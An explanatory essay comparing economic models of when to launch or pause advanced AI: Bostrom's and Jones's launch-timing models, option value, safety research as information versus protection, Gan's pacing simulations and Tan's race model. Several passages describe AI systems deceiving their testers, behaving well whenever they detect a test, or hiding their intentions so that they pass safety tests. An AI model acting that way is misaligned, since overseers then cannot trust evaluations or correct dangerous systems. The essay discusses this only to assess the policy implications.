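Whether people should run the AI depends on what a year of life is worth. In the United States it is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. That is about six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of death, a loss equivalent to about 6 percent of consumption, so people should run it. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because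 the loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss would already be about 12 percent of consumption, so they should never start.

As people grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and being alive matters more. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which here is relative risk aversion over consumption.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
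|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The model treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, so these years measure how much people use the AI, not when they stop. Jones says the yearly risks are "completely made up". A small change in γ, which economists cannot measure well, lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to one in twenty-five.

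In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. With γ at 2, growth of 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption, available immediately, justifies only 7.1 percent, because someone who is already comfortable gains little from more. If the AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the same growth justifies a risk of up to 29 percent. Jones explains that a longer life and a lower chance of extinction are "in the same units", so diminishing returns to money do not apply. His model and Bostrom's both imply that a high risk can be worth taking for longer lives, but rarely for wealth.

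Unlike the climate modelers, Jones can tie the level of utility to data, because he sets the constant in his formula so that a year of life has its observed value. But that value is estimated from the choices of people who accept slightly more dangerous jobs or buy safer cars, and it measures what they would pay to protect their own lives. Jones notes that his planner considers the death of 10 percent of the population as bad as a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and that many people would disagree.

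Jones's second model, like Bostrom's first calculation, compares building AI now with never building it. Jones adds that it may be best to delay an AI until people have made it as safe as they can, and that calculations like his apply after that.

### Which losses count

Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarises, gives a rule for when to launch superintelligence. Humanity faces a one-off risk p at launch and a background hazard h for each year it waits. The chance of surviving both is (1 − p) multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait. A planner should wait as long as the probability of a safe launch, 1 − p, is growing proportionally faster than h. If a year of research would raise that probability from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional gain of 1.1 percent, the planner should do the research unless the hazard is above 1.1 percent a year.

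If h is the rate at which individuals die, this is almost exactly Bostrom's rule for people now alive. If h is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity, h is far smaller. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and that the launch risk is now 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A planner who counts individual deaths at Bostrom's rate then waits eight months, while one who counts only the end of humanity waits 29 years, until the launch risk is below 1 percent. The two planners agree about the technology and every probability, and differ only in what they count as a loss.

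Bostrom once argued for the second way of counting. He cites his 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, for the point that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction and everyone who might ever live counts equally. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, with each year worth the same, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent would raise the expected total by about 1.1 percent, which is worth a delay of 11 million years. Bostrom's 2013 paper, quoted in Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!*, values cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred times the value of a million lives.

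The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the view that AI needs a different analysis from housing policy or medicine, a view it says is founded on *Astronomical Waste*. Some opponents of this view argue that forecasters struggle to predict the effects of policies over decades, so they cannot know the effects over billions of years. This is a good objection to detailed plans for the far future, but a weaker one to arguments about extinction, because we know without a forecast that extinction is permanent.

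Another essay, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, distinguishes AI from an asteroid, which would kill everyone and also prevent any future civilisation. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, so a strict utilitarian would need to ask whether what it went on to do had any value. Most people who fear extinction would not be consoled by that value, because they care about human beings in particular and not only about total welfare.

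### Objections to counting only the living

Between the two extremes, a little concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch for the living comes after nine years, when the risk is about 19 percent and their life expectancy is about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would be about 6 percent.

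The mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's choice of ethical view largely determines his result, and that a planner who measures welfare by length and quality of life ignores what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

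Bostrom thinks that people's concerns for one another roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Haggstrom replies that this argument covers only people now alive. Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks delay does no harm, but it assumes that all these groups would receive the treatments.

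Other critics of the paper made similar objections, and Bostrom answered some of them. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critics pointed to climate policies, which governments plan decades ahead, and to nuclear waste, which governments mean to contain for centuries. He answered that governments spend far more on present consumption and often leave debts to their successors. But governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether any will exist.

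Another objection is that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most people would refuse to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares at all about the future should think the 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replies that his first calculation was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that some people object more to unequal outcomes than to unequal chances. The objection still applies to his later models, in which the launch often happens at a risk of 10 percent or more.

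Other critics said that Bostrom's model left out outcomes worse than death that AI might produce, such as permanent servitude. They also said that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. His model covers the case in which the death rate drops sharply before the launch, but does not estimate how likely that is.

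### Do deaths during a delay create an option value for going ahead?

The deaths that Bostrom counts are permanent, so Arrow and Fisher's argument may seem to apply to them. On this view, delay is also irreversible, and the chance to learn more should make a planner less willing to delay.

But the deaths leave the planner's later choices open, so they add to the cost of waiting, c, without giving any quasi-option value to going ahead. That cost can still be high enough that she should train now, as when it was 60 in the worked example.

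Death removes every option for the person who dies, and this is a large part of what makes it bad. But a planner who has put the right value on a longer life has already counted the choices the person would have made with it, so adding an option value would count those choices twice.

Delay does affect the options if it prevents later training, for example if a pause turns into a ban that nobody can lift. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Officials who are healthy and comfortable might always prefer to launch a few decades later, and their successors could feel the same, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about it happening under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

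In the worked example, waiting to learn is worth 90. If the pause has a probability b of becoming permanent, waiting is worth only 90 × (1 − b), because a system that nobody may train is worth 0. Training now is worth 49, so it is the better choice only if b is above about 46 percent. Another disaster during the wait could also remove the option to train later. Suppose that disaster would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, with a loss of 500, and that a safe system trained now would certainly prevent it. The planner should then train now if the chance of the disaster is above about 7 percent. This assumes that AI would be a perfect defence, so the true threshold would be higher.

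If a ban were certain to follow a delay, waiting would have no option value, because the planner could not use anything she learned. Training would have an option value only if she could also change course afterwards. If she can discover that a trained system is dangerous in time to withdraw it, at a loss of 100 instead of 500, training now is worth 0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 100, or 89. It is worth 49 if she learns nothing or cannot act on what she learns. The difference of 40 is a quasi-option value in favour of training. It requires both that waiting rules out training later and that a trained system can still be withdrawn. People who fear a loss of control expect nearly the reverse.

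### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Some supporters of faster AI argue that option value would also have been a reason to delay the Industrial Revolution and most other material and social progress, since large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones. Because those delays would have been a mistake, they conclude that the argument for delaying AI is mistaken too.

One answer is that the good outcome does not prove that people at the time were right to be confident, just as a driver who runs a red light and arrives safely still took a bad risk. A stronger answer is that waiting has an option value only if it produces information that people can use. A ten-year pause in 1780 could not have shown what coal would do to the climate two centuries later, because the science did not exist and the most important evidence would come from burning the coal. The pause would have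 delayed the gains and taught people very little. Steam engines also spread one mine and one mill at a time, and no single engine threatened to end all later choice.

The same rule can therefore favour building steam engines without delay but waiting on AI. If the chance of a catastrophe from the first steam engines was 1 in 10,000, then with the example's loss of 500 the expected loss was 0.05, and any delay that gave up more than 0.05 in benefits was a mistake. At a probability of 1 in 10, the planner should accept a delay that gives up as much as 56 in benefits, provided that she would learn from research during the delay whether the system is safe. The comparison with steam shows that irreversibility alone is not enough reason to wait. Anyone who argues for a pause in frontier training also has to show that researchers would learn enough from it, or improve the system's safety enough,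 to justify the lives lost in the meantime.

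## Models of safety research: buying information or buying protection

Safety research buys information when it shows how dangerous a system is, and protection when it makes the system less dangerous. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument covers only information, but most economic models of safety research are about protection.

### Adding protection to the worked example

In the worked example, the next system has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. If the planner waits one period, a safe system is worth 100 and a dangerous one loses 500. Training now is worth 49. Suppose a period of research halves the danger without revealing which kind of system she has. She would still train afterward, and waiting would then be worth more than training immediately.

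| What the wait brings | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Half the danger removed | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 | 70 |
| The truth about the system | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Both | 0.95 × 100 | 95 |

Protection alone adds 30 and information alone adds 50, but together they add only 55 because both prevent the same disasters. A planner who will learn the truth never trains a dangerous system, so making half of those systems safe prevents no losses. It only gives her one more safe system in every twenty cases, which is worth 5. Similarly, once research has halved the danger, learning the truth is worth 25 instead of 50. Estimating the two gains separately and adding them therefore overstates the case for a pause.

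With protection, the postponement value changes from a loss to a gain of 21 (70 − 49). The quasi-option value is 25, so being able to wait is worth 46 in total. The 21 does not depend on how the planner responds to what she learns, so even a developer that ignored its test results would gain it. Without any information, waiting is still better than training now if research removes more than 15 percent of the danger.

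Information and protection are hard to separate in a laboratory. Researchers who find that a model deceives its testers have gained information, which they may need before they can train the deception away. Similarly, the planner in the last row of the table learns the truth and can then repair half of the dangerous systems.

Protection can also backfire. In his 2021 essay *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder warns that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Suppose the danger is 0.3 and a developer counts only 250 of the loss of 500. Training is worth −5 to that developer, so it doesn't train. If published research lowers the danger to 0.25, training becomes worth 12.5 to the developer, and it goes ahead. That decision is worth −50 to the world.

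### Tests that make mistakes

No real test reveals the whole truth. Let d be the share of dangerous systems that a test catches, and f the share of safe systems that fail it by mistake. A planner who waits for the result and trains only a system that passes can expect

90(1 − f) − 50(1 − d) = 40 + 50d − 90f.

If the test gives no false alarms, waiting is better than training now when the test catches more than 18 percent of dangerous systems. The threshold is this low because a one-period delay loses only 9 on average, while a perfect test would prevent an expected loss of 50.

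False alarms quickly reduce the value of waiting. With a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 61. A system that fails the test has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous, so the planner is right not to train it, while one that passes still has a chance of about 5 percent. If the false-alarm rate were 30 percent, waiting would be worth only 43, and the planner should train now. Because most systems in the example are safe, an extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the value of waiting by more than an extra point of detection raises it.

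A false alarm here loses all of a system's benefit, because the planner never trains a system that fails the test. Suppose she could instead hold the system for another period, give up another 10 of its benefit, and then learn whether the alarm was false. With the same 60 and 10 percent, waiting would be worth about 69.

Repeating a test helps only if its mistakes are independent. Two independent tests that each catch 60 percent of dangerous systems together catch 84 percent, and with no false alarms the value of waiting rises from 70 to 82. But a dangerous system might pass because it behaves well whenever it detects a test. It would then pass later tests too, and waiting would still be worth 70 after a hundred of them. Experiments on actual models are needed to find out how far today's tests have this weakness.

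### A policy instead of a date

In the launch-timing models where a short pause is often best, Bostrom represents safety research by one number, the rate at which the risk falls. Another of his models separates protection from information and begins on the day when somebody could first deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The planner thinks the risk that a launch that day would kill everyone is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so her average estimate is 50 percent.

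Whatever the risk is, research lowers it at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe.

At these rates, the first test comes after about two months. By then research has cut all seven possible risks by a fifth, and the planner's average estimate is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. One result is rarely decisive, but several passes or failures in a row can be. Bostrom notes that such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

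The best plan is a policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep working given the date and the test results so far. Bostrom calculates it by working backwards from the last possible date. He then compares it with the best fixed launch date for a planner who considers the same seven possibilities but runs no tests. In his eight scenarios, AGI arrives after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and research outside the fast early period cuts the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year.

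| Years until AGI | Usual yearly cut in risk | Average wait without tests (years) | Average wait with tests (years) | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 | 5.05 | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 | 4.23 | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 | 3.23 | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 | 3.03 | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
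| 10 | 5% | 1.30 | 2.05 | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 | 1.09 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 | 0.93 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Tests lengthen the average wait in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the second row, a planner without tests waits more than six years for research to bring the risk down. With tests, she launches about two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk, because she can release the systems that keep passing. As in the worked example, information replaces some of the protection. In the third row, the planner without tests launches after about 16 months whatever the system is like. With tests, she holds back the systems that keep failing, so her average wait more than doubles.

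Uncertainty about the risk also delays the launch of safe systems. In the first scenario, a planner who knew that the risk was 1 percent would launch at once. A planner who has to learn the risk from tests waits an average of 1.4 years when it is 1 percent and 8.9 years when it is 99 percent.

The gains are under 4 percent in every scenario, which Bostrom attributes to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. In the first scenario, the fourth test comes only after about six years. The small gains are therefore poor evidence that testing real systems is worth little. His assumption about failures may also be too hopeful. A highly dangerous system in his model fails most of its tests, whereas one that hid its intentions might pass them all. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on decision-makers being willing and able to act on the results, and that real tests can guide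 later safety work, a benefit his model leaves out.

### Buying protection with money

A society can buy protection with money as well as with time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making it safer. He counts only people already alive. At the best share s,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

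Here δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption per person. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so the society should spend nearly 2 percent of its income.

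His fuller model gives a much larger answer. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that it arrives after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. By his equations, that would lower the risk only from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. The spending is still worthwhile because a 1 percent chance of losing a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000 per person, which is more than the yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

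Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He grants that the comparison has many limits and that there is little sign that 4 percent was the right amount. But it shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk that many AI experts consider smaller than the risk from AI.

If the risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the best share of GDP to spend falls to 8.3 percent. When Jones drew his uncertain inputs at random many times, the average best share was above 8 percent. But with the other inputs at their baseline values, the best spending is zero if the risk is below about a quarter of 1 percent, or if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. No data establish whether the true values are below these thresholds. In Jones's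 random draws, the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove ranges from 0 to 99 percent.

The planner in this model neither waits nor learns. If spending more money increases protection as quickly as taking more time does, the result supports spending heavily on safety research while development continues, and a pause would be unnecessary. A pause makes more sense if research takes time regardless of spending, as the pacing model below assumes.

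### Proposals for pacing

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, set out ways to do this within the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability are developed, in one country or worldwide, and focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. It thinks the American government could already require such pacing at short notice.

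It lists four options. The first is a temporary pause in improving frontier systems, during which a company uses its computing power to serve customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The third requires a company to use older models for its AI research, perhaps nine months behind its best. The fourth caps risk, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

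### Protection as a stock

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these options in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He models the period between two milestones used by the AI Futures Project, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

At full speed, a developer gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and its own models speed up its capability research, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast.

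Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against the current system and all later ones. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best system and speed is how fast F is rising. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a system of that capability in the world. It builds up with every month that passes. The term with k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the developer advances and not on how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, unless safety research uses the extra time to build up S. A complete pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

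In the terms used here, the months of a pause in Gan's model bring protection, though he calls them "learning". His regulator must choose a rule before she knows how productive safety research is, and she learns nothing from the research that would change the rule. The pause has a positive postponement value but no quasi-option value. Irreversibility matters in the model only because a catastrophe ends everything, which makes lowering its hazard very valuable.

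### What a month's pause is worth

Monthly hazards add up. A hazard of 0.01 a month makes 0.12 in a year, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which here is about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a total of 1.386. The value of pausing for a month, measured in hazard avoided, is

m × A − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the total remaining hazard, and w is the monthly hazard of pausing with the current system. At the start of the period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause avoids about 0.117 of hazard. That would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

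The benefit of a pause shrinks as the developer advances, because less hazard lies ahead for the new knowledge to reduce and the current system becomes more dangerous to keep running. If the share of computing power for safety research stays the same, a month's pause raises the risk from about month 16 of the 18 onward. Three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the start and moves all its capability research to safety. Knowledge grows about twice as fast as usual, and by the end of the year this knowledge has cut all later hazard by about 89 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 15 percent. When the developer resumes, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, reaching every milestone exactly a year later than it would have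 without the pause.

### When to pause

Gan also tests the two reasons for pausing later, which are that stronger systems may make safety research more productive and that knowledge about weak systems may lose its value. He applies them to a year-long pause, first separately and then together.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
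|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

When research grows more productive but old knowledge keeps its value, the pause should still come first, because the protection early knowledge gives against everything that follows outweighs the gain from better research later. Waiting is better only when research grows more productive and old knowledge also loses value, and then it lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points. In that case the regulator loses little by starting too early, but starting far too late can be worse than not pausing at all.

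This gives some support to the view that a pause is most useful once strong systems exist, which Bostrom's two-phase model also supports. But the two models differ on when the danger arises. In Bostrom's, it all comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished system without risk before then. In Gan's, the finished system is the most dangerous one to keep running, so even the best late pause comes in the middle of the period.

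How the developer uses the pause matters more than when it happens. Gan adjusts each proposal to delay some milestone by a year and calculates how much it lowers the 75 percent risk. He repeats the calculation assuming that safety research is only a quarter as productive.

| Rule | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Fall if research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
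| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 (a rise) |
| Cap on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 (a rise) |

The pause in the second row is less effective than the earlier one because the developer returns to full research effort afterwards. Minimum shares work well because they move computing power into safety research from the start. The cap works badly in this simulation because the developer slows down only when its hazard reaches the limit, which happens late, when each extra month with the existing systems is most dangerous. A lower hazard can still add up to a greater total risk if it lasts for more months. These are particular designs, and Gan notes that a developer could meet a cap in other ways, such as by doing more safety research earlier.

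If safety research does nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and older models by 16.8. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause and it later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that the step hazard rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, a burst of progress after a pause could be more dangerous than no pause, a risk that the AI Futures Project also raises.

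### Whose numbers they are

The scenario's main numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. They include the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 18 months, and the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, about a year. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from a fourth judgment, that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors measured each company's risk and the government capped it. He treats this policy as equivalent to a year's pause at the start without growth in computing power, then solves for the productivity that produces the 40 percent.

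The scenario assumes that a year's pause would greatly reduce the risk, so it cannot show that this is true. It is more informative about the assumption's consequences, such as the advantage of moving computing power to safety research or the danger of pausing late. Some of these results hold even when the scenario changes a lot. With a 36-month period instead of 18, a pause at the start is still best if knowledge keeps its value. But if half of the knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 21, even when the productivity of research never changes.

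Gan cites lower risk estimates from other forecasters. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower overall risk leaves his best starting dates unchanged but reduces the benefit of a pause. With everything else the same, a year's pause for safety research at the start would lower a full-speed risk of 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and a risk of 1 percent by about 0.9 points. At that lower risk, the pause would save about as many people as die in an ordinary year (0.8 percent), some of whom faster progress might have saved.

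The model leaves out those deaths. It includes the loss to customers, who get less computing power and wait longer for better systems, but this loss is listed alongside the risk without converting one into the other.

### Promising safety and speed together

A regulator may want to promise that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind a rival's. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no milestone may come more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve the hazard nearly six times to get below it.

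Even if all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so building the knowledge takes at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can ensure that the knowledge is complete by the deadline.

Gan then constructs a policy that can keep them. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then uses an eighth of it to repeat its original development path and keeps the rest on safety. This works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at 69 percent the remaining risk is 8 percent. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. It is not known whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed value.

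In these calculations, devoting more computing power to safety protects far less than delay does. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 percent to 100 percent makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast. Half of the usual growth needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers learn some things by studying the systems they run, and the other half has diminishing returns to computing power. Gan chose these returns for illustration, just as Jones had to choose a range for the effectiveness of money.

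Information could help here in the way Arrow and Fisher described. If the regulator had evidence that safety research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes, she could choose a policy with seven and a half months of full-time safety research instead of a year. Customers would then lose about 4 percent of five years' service instead of 13. Because the evidence would change her decision, it would be valuable to have before she committed to a rule. As Gan points out, nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

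## Models with several decision-makers: rival developers and lawmakers

In the models so far, a single planner has the option to wait. Nobody else trains the system while she studies it, and she alone decides later whether to train it. A real developer has rivals who can train while it waits, and if a legislature waits, the developers make the decision.

In the worked example, training now is worth 49 and waiting to learn is worth 90. Suppose a rival trains an equally risky system during the wait with probability q. A planner who cares about the whole world gets 49 if that happens, just as if she had trained the system herself, so waiting is worth 90(1 − q) + 49q. This is never less than 49, so she should still wait. A developer that wants the benefits for itself gets none of them if the rival goes first, but still faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 50. Waiting is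 worth 90(1 − q) − 50q to that developer, so it should train now if q is above about 29 percent.

The planner also has a reason to hurry if the rival is more careless than she is. If the rival's system had a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, training it would be worth −12 to the world, and she should train first if q is above about 40 percent. This assumes that training first would stop the rival from training its more dangerous system, which may not be true.

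### Why rivals move early

Suppose a supermarket chain is thinking of opening a store in a small town. If the town grows, the store will gain 100, and if not, it will lose 40. The chances are even, so opening now is worth 30 on average. If the chain waits a year to see whether the town grows, the gain falls to 90, but the chain can avoid the loss by not opening. Waiting is worth 45 on average, so a chain with no competitor should wait.

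Now suppose two chains want the site and the town has room for one store. If both wait, each has an even chance of getting the site, and that chance is worth 22.5. A chain that opens while the other waits gets 30, so both open at once. Each then has an even chance of being first, which is worth only 15. Economists call it preemption when each side gives up the value of waiting because the other may take the prize first.

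A larger possible loss can make rivals wait instead of preempting each other, provided that the loss falls on whoever moves. If a store would lose 60 instead of 40 when the town failed to grow, opening now would be worth only 20, and each chain would prefer to wait if the other also waited. Weeds (2002) similarly found that enough uncertainty can lead rivals in a research race to hold back together.

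### A race with a shared catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would also fall on the side that held back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equally matched states racing to deploy advanced AI. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss to each state from a catastrophe, and S the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. The leader expects

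(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I. A state that expects its rival to deploy therefore prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.9, I is 10 and S is 0, so the winner takes everything. The table gives the smallest V at which each decision-maker would deploy.

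| Decision-maker | If D is 500 | If D is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A state racing a rival | 11 | 11 |
| A state with no rival, counting its own loss | 67 | 567 |
| A planner, counting both states' losses | 122 | 1,122 |

If V is 50 and D is 500, going first is worth −15 and going second −50, so both states race even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back its first strike can expect to survive, so a greater loss makes each side more reluctant to strike.

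The comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to both. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would prefer 0 to −15, and a larger D would make it even less willing to deploy. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will continue regardless. He reports that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which models the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible because in both, a state's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the size of the catastrophe matters only if mutual restraint is still possible.

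Time spent on safety research raises π in Tan's model, so waiting brings protection. Neither state ever learns whether its system is safe, and Tan leaves valuing the option to wait for later work. His model can explain why rivals would give up that option, but not how much they lose by doing so.

States may also disagree about who is more careful. If a state thinks its own system has a 0.9 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.8, it believes that going first halves the expected loss from a catastrophe. This adds 50 to the advantage of going first if the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 500, and 500 if D is 5,000. Fear of a catastrophe can then speed up the race. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race unless it also led to new rules. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model after the attack by OpenAI's agents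 is a counterexample, though a delay of a few weeks may not be long enough to lose a lead.

### Does the winner take everything?

Tan argues that the first state with advanced AI would dominate its rival in every field, so S is close to 0. He gives no measurement to support this. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a rival would soon have a similar system. But a lead of a few months could be decisive if the first system quickly improved itself.

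If the losing state gets a quarter of the value, the racing threshold in the example rises only from 11 to 22, still far below the planner's threshold of 122. The two thresholds are equal when the losing state's share is about 45 percent. If the catastrophe were worse, the share needed to make them equal would be closer to half.

The result is more sensitive to the model's assumption that one state's gain is the other's loss. Some benefits of AI would reach both states whoever went first, as a new medicine might, and these cancel out as the catastrophe does. If nine-tenths of the value were shared in this way, the states would be racing for the remaining tenth, and the threshold would rise from 11 to 111. The case for a race is therefore much stronger for military power than for medicine.

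### Making the leader pay

A liability that a state pays only if its own system causes a catastrophe affects its choice between going first and going second. Tan shows that in a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2D, or 1,000 in the example, makes the leader wait as long as the planner would. The liability has to cover both the leader's own loss and its rival's, because both losses otherwise cancel out when the leader compares going first with going second. With this liability and V at 50, going first is worth −115 and going second is worth −50, so neither state wants to be first, and both can use the time for research.

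Nobody could collect liability payments after human extinction, so Tan proposes that a developer put up money in advance, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. This penalty differs from the liability in his equations. A developer with a certificate would lose nothing even if its system were dangerous, so the penalty could be no more effective than the certifier's tests.

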